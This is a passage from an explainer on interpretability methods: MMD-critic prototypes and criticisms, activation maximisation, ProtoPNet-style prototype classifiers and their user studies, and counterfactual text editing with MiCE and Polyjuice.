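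$$\text{MMD}^2 = 0.344 - 2\times 0.434 + 1 \approx 0.48$$

| Candidate | Average similarity to the data | MMD² as the only prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.84 |

MMD-critic therefore chooses 1. The number closest to the mean of 2.25 is 2, but only because 6 pulls the mean upwards. With this kernel, 6 is so unlike the other numbers that replacing it with 600 would not change MMD-critic's choice.

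### Greedy search and its guarantee

With 1,000 images there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten prototypes, so no program can try them all. MMD-critic uses greedy search. It picks the best single prototype, then repeatedly adds the image that lowers MMD² most until it has ten. That takes 9,955 comparisons. In the example, greedy search would choose 6 as the second prototype because that lowers MMD² to 0.16, while adding 0 or 2 would lower it only to 0.25.

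Greedy search can miss the best combination, because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. A well-known theorem limits the loss in some cases. It concerns the score

$$J(S)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)-\text{MMD}^2$$

where $S$ is the set of prototypes and an empty set scores 0. If adding a prototype never lowers the score, and each addition helps less the more prototypes there already are (a property called submodularity), greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, or about 63%.

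Kim and colleagues give a condition under which they say the theorem applies. Among other things, no two different data points may have a similarity above

$$\frac{k^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

where $k^*$ is the similarity of a data point to itself, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. For four data points the limit is 1/85, or about 0.012. The similarity of 0.37 between 0 and 1 is far above that, so the example has no guarantee. The score does in fact fall at the first step, from 0 to −0.13.

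For 1,000 images, the limit is about one billionth. A user can always meet it by making γ large enough, but then almost no two images count as similar, and none is noticeably more typical than the rest. The guarantee therefore covers kernels too narrow to be much use. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so greedy search may still work well with a wider kernel, but the user has to check the result.

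### Finding what the prototypes miss

To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares the data with the prototypes at a single point:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,z_j)$$

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent the data around $x$, and a negative value means they over-represent it. The method looks for large values of either sign among the data points that are not prototypes.

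With 1 as the only prototype, the witness value at 6 is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. At 0 and 2 it is 0.347 − 0.368, or about −0.02, so 6 is the criticism.

When the user wants several criticisms, the method scores a set of them by summing their absolute witness values and adding a diversity term, the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two criticisms with a similarity of 0.9, the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the term is −1.66. For two with a similarity of 0.1, the term is only −0.01. Without this term, the method could choose five photographs of the same dog in the same raincoat.

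A peer reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper objected that this step looks like outlier detection, and that the experiments did not compare it with any existing outlier method. Among 1,000 images, a single picture unlike any other has a witness value of about 0.001, while a picture from a group of 50 nearly identical ones, none of which is a prototype, has a value of about 0.05. MMD-critic would therefore pick one of the 50 first, whereas many outlier detectors would pick the lone picture. This difference does not show whether people learn more from the overlooked group. Kim and colleagues listed a comparison with outlier methods as future work.

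### Handwritten digits and dogs

Kim and colleagues first tested the prototypes without human readers. They ran MMD-critic on USPS, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and built a classifier that gives each new image the label of its nearest prototype. If the prototypes cover the common ways of writing a 7, most new 7s should be closer to one of those than to a prototype of another digit. The classifier did about as well as, or better than, classifiers based on k-medoids and another prototype method. MMD-critic was particularly good at choosing the first few prototypes, which matters most if a person will look at them.

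One version of the method used the labels when choosing images, by setting the similarity between images of different digits to 0. It did slightly worse than the version that ignored the labels. The test didn't use the criticisms. Kim and colleagues only inspected them, and judged that they captured unusual ways of writing digits.

The digits are small and centred, so comparing them pixel by pixel works reasonably well. It wouldn't work for photographs of dogs, because two pictures of the same beagle from different angles differ in almost every pixel. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) notes a separate statistical problem. Estimates of the witness function become poor when the data have many features, so it helps to reduce the number of features first.

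Kim and colleagues compared photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories, using embeddings of 2,048 numbers from an image network. The prototypes for two dog breeds were ordinary pictures of the breed. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. A viewer can recognise all of these immediately, but which images count as typical depends on the network's embeddings. If the network had ignored colour, the black-and-white photograph might not have stood out.

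### Do criticisms help people?

Kim and colleagues also ran a small pilot with people. In each question, participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new picture belonged to. They saw the groups in four different ways.

| What represented each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
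| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| A random selection of the same size | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 images per species | 56% | 1.86 |

Criticisms appear to improve accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and add about 20 seconds per question. But the slides Kim and colleagues presented list only three participants, with 21 questions each. The paper lists four, all men, and counts the first three questions as practice, which leaves 18 scored questions each, or 72 answers in total. If the four conditions had equal shares, each had 18 answers, and the advantage of adding criticisms is about two answers, which could easily be luck. Even the 20-point lead of prototypes over random pictures would be only three or four answers.

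A reviewer added that Kim and colleagues should have tried randomly chosen criticisms, which might have worked just as well. Kim and colleagues called their pilot study preliminary and planned a larger one. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which images people should label, still cites the pilot as evidence that criticisms are useful.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar test with many more answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw six classes, each represented by six images, and assigned a new image to one of the classes. Besides MMD-critic, they tested two ways of choosing images that use a classifier. The first takes the images the classifier is most confident about as prototypes and those it is least confident about as criticisms. The second makes tiny adversarial changes to each image in steps. Images that the classifier still gets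 right after ten steps are prototypes, and images that it gets wrong after one step are criticisms.

| Method of choosing | Six prototypes | Three prototypes and three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |

With random pictures, the workers were right 49.8% of the time. The figures come from 1,600 answers, about 230 for each condition, so each is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. MMD-critic with criticisms did almost the same as random pictures. In Stock and Cisse's results, adding criticisms helped only with the adversarial method, and by an amount well within the uncertainty, although they write that it always helped.

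One explanation is that the number of images was fixed, so three criticisms replaced three prototypes. A black-and-white beagle takes a place that an ordinary one could have filled, and most new pictures are fairly ordinary. But the pilot also fixed the number of images, so this doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. The most likely explanation is that the pilot was too small to measure anything reliably.

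Participants in both studies sorted pictures into their true groups. No model's predictions were involved, so neither study was a simulation test. The results show at most how well people learn what red foxes look like.

### From a summary of data to an explanation of a model

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls MMD-critic a "before the model" method because it analyses only the dataset. Khanna, Kim and colleagues, who developed MMD-critic, write in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) that it is useful for exploring data but has not been extended to explaining a model. Its prototypes show what beagles in the dataset typically look like, whereas a prototype of a model's class should show what the model typically calls a beagle, so the model has to be used in choosing it.

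The simplest way is to run MMD-critic separately within each predicted class. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs "beagle", but 200 of them show basset hounds. If the prototypes reflect those proportions, about two in ten will be basset hounds, and a viewer can see that the classifier confuses the two breeds. Running the method on photographs that people had labelled "beagle" would produce only beagles. Both sets of prototypes would be headed "beagle", so a viewer needs to know which labels were used. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) ran MMD-critic within a class to measure how close counterfactual images come to typical members of the class they are meant to join.

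A developer can also spot-check the model by printing its prediction next to each prototype and criticism of the data. If the model labels the beagle in the raincoat an "umbrella", the developer has found a mistake that an average accuracy of 99% would hide, after looking at perhaps 200 images instead of 100,000. But MMD-critic still selects the images without using the model, so they may include none of the images on which the model behaves strangely.

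Stock and Cisse's adversarial method does use the model's behaviour, and it found a racial skew that a summary of the data would probably have missed. Of ImageNet's training pictures of basketball, 53% included at least one Black person and 55% at least one white person. Among the prototypes they inspected, the figures were 78% and 44%, and among the criticisms they were about 20% and 90%. Prototypes chosen to match the data should have stayed near the training figures.

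Stock and Cisse then collected pairs of photographs from the internet that differed mainly in people's skin colour. The network labelled every picture with a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. Stock and Cisse chose the pairs for this test, so the result doesn't show how often the network makes the mistake, but it supports what the prototypes suggested.

### Taking the kernel from the model

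The similarities between images can also be computed from the model itself. DEEL's *MMDCritic*, part of the software library Xplique, lets the user cut a network at a chosen layer and compare images by their embeddings at that layer. The embeddings have to come from the model being explained, because prototypes chosen with another network's embeddings describe how that other network arranges the images.

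Khanna and colleagues use a Fisher kernel, which goes further into the model. For each data point, it takes the gradient of the model's log-likelihood, a list of numbers that indicates how each weight would have to change for the model to fit that data point better. Two data points are similar if they would move the weights in the same direction:

$$\kappa(x_i,x_j)=g_i^{\top}\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}g_j$$

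Here $g_i$ is the gradient for $x_i$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information matrix, which rescales the gradients. Suppose the dataset contains the same photograph twice, first labelled "beagle" and then, by mistake, "basset hound". A Gaussian kernel on the pixels gives the two copies a similarity of 1. But training on the first copy would raise the model's probability of "beagle" and training on the second would lower it, so the Fisher kernel gives them a negative similarity.

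In a toy experiment, Khanna and colleagues scattered 1,200 points over a square, each with one of two labels, and fitted a simple classifier. For one chosen point, the Gaussian kernel ranked the nearest points as most similar, whatever their labels. The Fisher kernel ranked points by their labels and their effect on the fitted classifier, and its selection looked quite different.

The negative values break one of the conditions for MMD-critic's guarantee, and Khanna and colleagues use another greedy algorithm, which also gives the chosen examples weights. The size of the matrix is a bigger obstacle, since it would have 625 trillion entries for a network with 25 million weights. Khanna and colleagues found that leaving it out made their results much worse, so in practice one would have to approximate it. As with embeddings, a viewer can't see why the kernel treats two photographs as similar.

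A different solution is to build the classifier around prototypes from the start, as ProtoPNet does.

### How many prototypes, and which kernel?

The user of MMD-critic chooses the number of prototypes, and this choice determines what counts as unusual. In the four-point example, 6 is the criticism if there is one prototype. With two prototypes, 6 becomes a prototype, the witness value at 0 and 2 rises to 0.16, and one of those becomes the criticism, although both are right next to the typical value 1. A viewer who finds a dog in a costume among the criticisms therefore can't conclude that such pictures are rare, because it may have been selected only after more unusual pictures had become prototypes.

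One way to choose the number of prototypes is to plot MMD² against it and stop where the curve flattens. In the example, the values are 0.48, 0.16, 0.07 and 0, which suggests stopping at two. ProtoDash, a later method (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017), can stop when another prototype would improve the fit by less than a threshold, though somebody still has to set the threshold. When people are going to look at the images, it may be more sensible to base the number on how much time they have. A doctor with ten minutes can look carefully at perhaps 20 images.

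The kernel matters at least as much. If γ is 100 in the example, no two numbers count as similar, and all four are equally good prototypes. If γ is 0.01, even 0 and 6 have a similarity of 0.70, and MMD-critic chooses 2 as the prototype because it is closest to the mean. The witness value is −0.05 at 1 and only −0.02 at 6, so the criticism is now 1, the former prototype, and the outlier 6 is the best represented of the remaining numbers.

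If the prototypes serve as a classifier, as they did for the handwritten digits, the user can try several values of γ and keep the one that classifies new images best. Without labels, the user can't do this. In *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016) propose choosing the kernel that gives a statistical test the best chance of telling two samples apart, such as real images and a generator's output. That method needs both samples beforehand, but in MMD-critic one of the samples is the set of prototypes, which can't be selected until there is a kernel.

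The model's embeddings determine which aspects of an image count, but a Gaussian kernel on those embeddings still needs a value for γ. Users can run the method with several values and trust the prototypes and criticisms that recur.

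## Prototypes taken from inside an image classifier

MMD-critic selects prototypes by comparing existing images with one another. Prototypes can also come from the image classifier itself, in two main ways. Activation maximisation generates the image that most raises the classifier's score for a class. ProtoPNet is a classifier that learns typical parts of its training images and classifies new images by comparing them with those parts.

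### Generating the image with the highest class score

Like the search for a counterfactual, activation maximisation holds the network's weights fixed and changes the image. It usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score for a class such as "beagle". The objective is

$$x^\star=\arg\max_x\ s_c(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$, $R(x)$ is the regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The image doesn't have to stay close to any original, so the result describes the class rather than a single prediction.

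Without the regulariser, the result looks like coloured noise. In the earlier classifier, 150,528 pixel weights with an average size of 0.01 determine the score for "basset hound". The highest possible score comes from setting each pixel value to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The resulting image scores about 753 higher than a plain grey picture. A photograph of a basset hound scores far lower, because its neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values, so positive and negative weights largely cancel out.

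A common regulariser therefore penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose four pixels in a row have the weights 0.03, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.01. Without a regulariser, the best values are 1, 0, 1 and 0, a striped pattern with a score of 0.06. Let $R$ be the sum of squared differences between neighbours. With λ at 0.01, the best values are 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.5. With λ at 0.1, they are 1, 0.975, 1 and 0.95, an almost even bright patch with a score of 0.041. A penalty that only keeps pixels close to grey would reduce the contrast of the stripes but not remove them.

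The regulariser makes the image readable by excluding patterns that its designer considers unnatural. If the classifier relies on faint patterns that people don't use, as in one theory of adversarial examples, the regulariser may remove the patterns a viewer needs to know about. The image also shows only an extreme case. A classifier may give high scores to both side views of beagles and close-ups of their faces, but a single image may show only one.

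### Generated images compared with real ones

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people predict what a network responds to. They studied feature maps inside the network rather than class scores. A feature map contains the outputs of one learned filter at every position in the image, and its activation for that image is the average of these outputs. The filter may respond to stripes, for example, or to part of an object.

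In each trial of the first experiment, participants saw nine images that activated a feature map strongly and nine that activated it very little. They had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly. In some trials, the 18 reference images were generated by a popular activation maximisation method. In others, they were photographs from ImageNet with extremely high or low activations.

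Ten people who knew about image networks took part, and the experiment covered 45 feature maps. They were right 92% of the time with real photographs and 82% with generated images. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with generated images.

In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 feature maps, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with generated images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and about 65% with generated images. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the ten experts.

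One objection is that real reference photographs have an unfair advantage because the two photographs to choose from are also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to real images, so the test should measure that. They also made the test easy on purpose by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes, so the accuracies are closer to the best people can achieve than to what they would achieve with ordinary pictures.

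This result is about individual units, however, and may not carry over to prototypes of a class. Nobody knows what feature map 25 responds to until they see the reference images, whereas most people already know what a beagle looks like and could pick the right photograph without help. A useful test for classes would therefore have to include photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Until somebody runs one, the easiest prototypes to try are the real photographs with the highest class scores.

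### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Photographs with high class scores show what the classifier responds to, but the classifier doesn't use them to make its predictions. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed ProtoPNet to use prototypes in calculating its predictions. They trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. Its prototypes are patches of photographs showing, for example, a head or a wing, rather than whole data points.

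The first part of ProtoPNet is an ordinary image network that turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell contains an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers for one part of the photograph. A prototype is an embedding of the same length, and ProtoPNet has ten for each species, or 2,000 in total.

It compares each prototype with all 49 cells and keeps the highest similarity:

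$$g_j(x)=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $p_j$ is the prototype, $z$ is the embedding in a cell, and ε is a small number that keeps the score finite when $p_j$ and $z$ are identical. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. Only the highest-scoring cell counts, so the bird's head can be anywhere in the picture.

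The score for species $c$ is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$s_c(x)=\sum_j w_{cj}\,g_j(x)$$

Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two prototypes add 10.891 to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker". The species' other eight prototypes add their similarities too. ProtoPNet calculates the scores for the other 199 species in the same way and predicts the species with the highest score.

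Training has three stages. In the first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The training algorithm adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, to bring a cell in each photograph close to a prototype of the right species and to move cells away from prototypes of the wrong ones.

At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, and there is no picture of it. An earlier network by some of the same researchers used a second network to draw its prototypes, but this failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. The second stage of ProtoPNet's training avoids the problem by projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding from a real photograph of the same species:

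$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

The set $Z_j$ contains every cell of every training photograph of that species. The dataset has about 30 original photographs per species, or about 1,470 cells. After projection, a user can look at the photograph patch that the prototype came from. The third stage adjusts the weights again and pushes the negative ones towards 0, so that the score for a woodpecker depends mainly on resemblance to woodpeckers and less on a lack of resemblance to sparrows.

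Projection changes the prototypes, so it could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the leading species is far enough ahead. The required lead is

$$2m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of prototypes per species and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes the lead has to be more than 13.8 points. The proof therefore covers only predictions with a clear winner, though closer ones may survive projection too.

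Chen and colleagues tested six image networks with and without ProtoPNet's prototypes. With the prototypes, accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher than without them. The researchers gave examples to support the claim that people can follow ProtoPNet's reasoning, but the main text reports no experiment on people.

### Patches that match only in the network

ProtoPNet does predict by summing similarities, but it computes them from embeddings, so two matched patches don't show what the network compared. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds an explanation of the learned prototypes.

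In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) looked for tiny changes to a photograph that would make ProtoPNet match a prototype to a clearly wrong part of the image. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head first matched the head of the bird in the photograph. After they added noise too faint for a person to see, the prototype matched the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity, though the network still named the right species.

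They repeated this on 200 correctly classified photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. For each photograph, they tried to move the five best-matching prototypes to another location, and counted a success if at least one moved. This is a lenient criterion, since the other four could stay where they were. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one base network and 93.0% with another. Training the network on altered images lowered the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

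In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files. This could happen without any tampering if the pictures came from different sources. The three networks they trained were right 80% to 82% of the time on test photographs with the same compression, but only 45% to 50% of the time on the original test photographs.

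The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from about half of the pictures. Accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to recognise the traces of compression, but the prototypes showed heads and wings, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the networks relied on anything else. Compressing random photographs of all species during training largely solved the problem, and accuracy was then 75% to 78% on both kinds of test photograph, but a developer would have to know about the compression to think of this fix.

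### What people can tell from the patches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. They recruited 50 people for each of 19 studies and hid the names of the bird species so participants had to rely on the explanations. For ProtoPNet, they showed the matched patches but left out most technical details, such as the weights.

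In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones, so the patches were more convincing when the prediction was correct. The rate for wrong predictions is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

In the second task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With ProtoPNet, they were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With heat maps from GradCAM, which highlight the regions of a photograph that mattered to an ordinary classifier, they were right 71.2% of the time. Kim, Meister and colleagues tested ProtoPNet in this task only on photographs it had classified correctly. They also tested GradCAM on photographs the classifier had got wrong,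 and participants' accuracy fell to 26.4%.

They also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked, and found no significant correlation between these ratings and ProtoPNet's ranking. The correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, with negative values meaning that people tended to agree with the network. The reported significance levels suggest that the test compared only ten ranks, so it could easily have missed moderate agreement. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and the network judge similarity differently.

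*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) provides stronger evidence. Davoodi and colleagues criticised HIVE for asking people to give ratings on a vague scale, for hiding the similarity scores, and for marking patches with rectangles that can cover more than the network responded to. They outlined the exact region the network responded to and ran three tests of their own on ProtoPNet and several related networks, using photographs of birds, cars, cats, dogs, and wild relatives of cats and dogs.

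In the first test, people judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the animal or car. In the second, they judged whether the prototype and the matching region of a new photograph showed the same thing. In the third, they saw the ten best-matching prototypes, each with a confidence level and a number standing for its class, and guessed which class the network had predicted.

| Network | Acceptable prototypes | Matches that looked similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
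|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Even for TesNet, whose prototypes almost everyone found acceptable, fewer than half of the matches looked similar. So people can understand a prototype and still not see why the network matched it to a region of the new photograph.

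Participants scored 96.0% with ProtoPNet, but they could get the answer without looking at the birds, by picking the class number that came up most often with high confidence. The test also left out every photograph for which using only the ten best prototypes would have changed the prediction. For ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, this excluded 88% of the bird photographs. The result shows that people can follow the final sum, which is much easier than HIVE's task of choosing between four sets of patches without scores.

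Davoodi and colleagues also explain why poor matches needn't hurt accuracy. The image only has to match the right class better than it matches the others. In ProtoPNet's formula, a squared distance of 1 from a prototype of the right class gives a similarity of 0.69, and a squared distance of 3 from a prototype of a wrong class gives 0.29, so the classifier picks the right class even though neither match is close. When they trained TesNet on seven kinds of animal with one prototype for each, it was right about 88% of the time, but its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched.

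### How later networks try to improve the match

Some of ProtoPNet's designers helped develop a successor, ProtoViT, which Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. It addresses the complaint that a rectangle often contains several features, such as a bird's throat, wing and part of a branch. A ProtoViT prototype has up to four small pieces, which can shift relative to one another to fit a bird in a different pose.

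ProtoViT compares a prototype with a photograph by first finding the piece and the patch that are most alike. It then matches the next piece to one of the neighbouring patches, and continues until every piece has its own patch. Training penalises prototypes whose pieces differ too much from one another and removes pieces that don't fit. The network scales up the total similarity of a prototype that has lost pieces so that it isn't at a disadvantage. For example, if one of four pieces is gone and the other three have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the network multiplies their sum of 2.4 by 4/3 to get 3.2.

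ProtoViT keeps the projection onto real patches. Ma and colleagues criticise another network, ProtoPFormer, for omitting this step because it reduced accuracy. Without projection, the nearest real patch may be far from the prototype, and a picture of that patch doesn't show what the network compares images with. ProtoViT kept projection without losing accuracy. With the three base networks Ma and colleagues tried, it recognised 82.9% to 85.8% of the birds, one to two points more than the same networks without prototypes.

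They also tested ProtoViT on a benchmark similar to Hoffmann and colleagues' first experiment. The benchmark adds adversarial noise to photographs and measures how much the prototypes' matches change, so lower numbers are better.

| Network | Change in location | Change in similarity score | Change in ranking | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5% | 8.2 |
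| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5% | 4.8 |
| ProtoViT | 21.7% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 2.6 |

ProtoViT's scores and rankings are the most stable, but its matches change location almost as much as ProtoPNet's and more than TesNet's. It also uses a different type of base network from the other three, which may explain some of the improvement. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the location problem remains. In both types of network, information from the whole photograph can flow into a single cell, so the displayed patch may not contain everything the network compared.

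The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider networks like ProtoPNet interpretable: the final step is a simple weighted sum, the prediction depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by design, and Davoodi and colleagues' third test confirms that people can follow the sum when ten prototypes are enough. Whether the third is true depends on the network, since people rejected about a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes but only one in twenty of TesNet's. None of the three reasons requires a prototype and its match to look alike to a person, and all the networks did badly on that kind of similarity.

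The evidence on how stable the matches are comes from automatic tests, including those with noise and compression. Ma and colleagues report user studies of ProtoViT in an appendix, but their comparison with the older networks in the table is also automatic. The HIVE study and the one by Davoodi and colleagues did test people, but always showed them ProtoPNet's explanation. Neither study tested whether participants could predict ProtoPNet's output for a new photograph without an explanation, as Hase and Bansal's stricter simulation test would.

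Birds are also an easy case, because anyone can see that a head doesn't match a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where people are less able to spot an absurd match. Ma and colleagues add that some features in mammograms have no established names, so a radiologist might not be able to say what two matched patches have in common.

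## Counterfactual texts, prototype texts and language models

Counterfactual texts are difficult to produce, but the changes in them are easy to identify. An algorithm can change a photograph without anyone noticing, whereas anyone who compares two versions of a film review can see that "superb" has been replaced with "wooden". Comparing the texts therefore gives a readable list of changes, which dermatologists had to write by hand for images of skin.

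### Why words need a different search

A counterfactual search in a table or image can change a value by a small step and check whether the prediction gets closer to the target. Words can't be changed in such small steps. A network represents each word as an embedding, but gradually shifting the embedding of "superb" towards that of "wooden" until the prediction changes would usually leave the algorithm with no text to show, because most points between two embeddings don't correspond to a word.

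A search for counterfactual texts could swap whole words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a review of 230 words allows 6.9 million swaps of a single word and about 24 trillion swaps of two. Most produce nonsense. A classifier might change its prediction for "the acting is refund", but that only shows how it handles gibberish. SEDC avoids this problem by only removing words, so it can't show which replacement words would change the prediction. Most newer methods use a language model, a network trained to predict words from their context, to generate replacements that fit the sentence.

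### How MiCE edits a review

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses two networks. The predictor is the classifier being explained, and it stays fixed. The editor is a language model that proposes new wording.

MiCE first trains the editor. It hides the 20% to 55% of a text's words that matter most to the predictor, measured by how strongly the predictor's score would respond to a small shift in each word's embedding. MiCE uses these shifts only to decide where to edit. It then puts the text's label, such as "positive", in front of the text and trains the editor to fill the gaps with the original words, so the editor learns which words suit both the surrounding text and the label.

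To explain a prediction, MiCE hides important words in the same way but puts the opposite label in front. Take this invented review, which the predictor calls positive:

> The plot is simple, the acting is superb and I loved every minute.

MiCE looks for the smallest share of words that it has to hide, using a binary search between 0% and 55%. The halfway point is 27.5%, or about four of the 13 words. If one of the editor's versions turns the prediction negative, MiCE tries hiding half as many. Suppose two words are enough and one isn't. The counterfactual might then be:

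> The plot is simple, the acting is wooden and I regretted every minute.

The list of changes has two lines, "superb" to "wooden" and "loved" to "regretted", and the edit changes 15% of the words.

For each share of words hidden, the editor generates 15 versions and MiCE runs the predictor on all of them. If none gets the desired prediction, MiCE keeps the three most promising versions and edits them further, for up to three rounds. Each later round can produce 180 versions. Editing a typical film review of about 230 tokens (words or parts of words) took around 15 seconds.

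Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three tasks. They measured fluency by comparing how well a language model could predict each word from the rest of the text before and after the edit. A fluency of 1 means the edited text is as natural as the original.

| Task | Validity | Words changed | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
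| Multiple-choice questions about a text | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

Both the choice of hidden words and the labels help keep the edits small. When MiCE hid random words while training the editor, the edits to film reviews grew from 17.3% to 25.7% of the words. Without labels in either stage, they grew to 36.9%.

One of the real reviews in the paper has 105 words and discusses a film set in the Second World War. The reviewer praises the "outstanding acting abilities" of the cast, calls the film "fun" and ends with a score of 7/10. MiCE changed the score to 4/10 and left the other 104 words alone, and the predictor switched from positive to negative. The list of changes has a single line:

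| Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|
| 7/10 | 4/10 |

A person would still call the edited review positive. The edit suggests that the classifier relies on the score and can ignore the rest of the review. To see whether this was common, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. MiCE removed 7/10, 8/10 and 10/10 unusually often when the target was "negative", and 4/10 when it was "positive". A developer could delete the scores from the training reviews so that the classifier has to learn from the rest of the text.

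MiCE doesn't guarantee that every change in an edit is necessary. In a story about a man's first flight in a small plane, its edit corrected the predictor's answer by rewording a joke, which a developer might take as a sign that the predictor misunderstands jokes. The edit also replaced "answered" with "said", which is very unlikely to have affected the answer.

On 76 film reviews, human editors and MiCE changed similar shares of the words, 14.9% and 17.9% on average, but MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that the people had altered. The human editors wanted to change the review's meaning, while MiCE only had to change the predictor's output. The low overlap may also mean that many different edits would work.

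### Writing first and consulting the classifier afterwards

MiCE needs access to the predictor's internal calculations and a newly trained editor for each task. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built a general writing tool instead. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of similar sentences and gave it eight codes for kinds of change, such as "negation", "insert" and "delete". Given "It is great for kids" and the code "negation", Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for kids". The user can also mark where the change should go.

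Polyjuice generates its variants without using any classifier. The user then runs the classifier on them and picks out the interesting ones. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, therefore questions how far such variants explain a model, because the model only filters what Polyjuice has generated. Filtering can't find a variant that Polyjuice never generated, and a general text generator isn't particularly likely to change 7/10 to 4/10.

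But the variants that leave the prediction unchanged can also be useful. If a classifier still labels "It is great for no one" as positive, it has a fault that no counterfactual would reveal. The variants are also mostly readable. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of them, depending on the task, were probably written by a native speaker.

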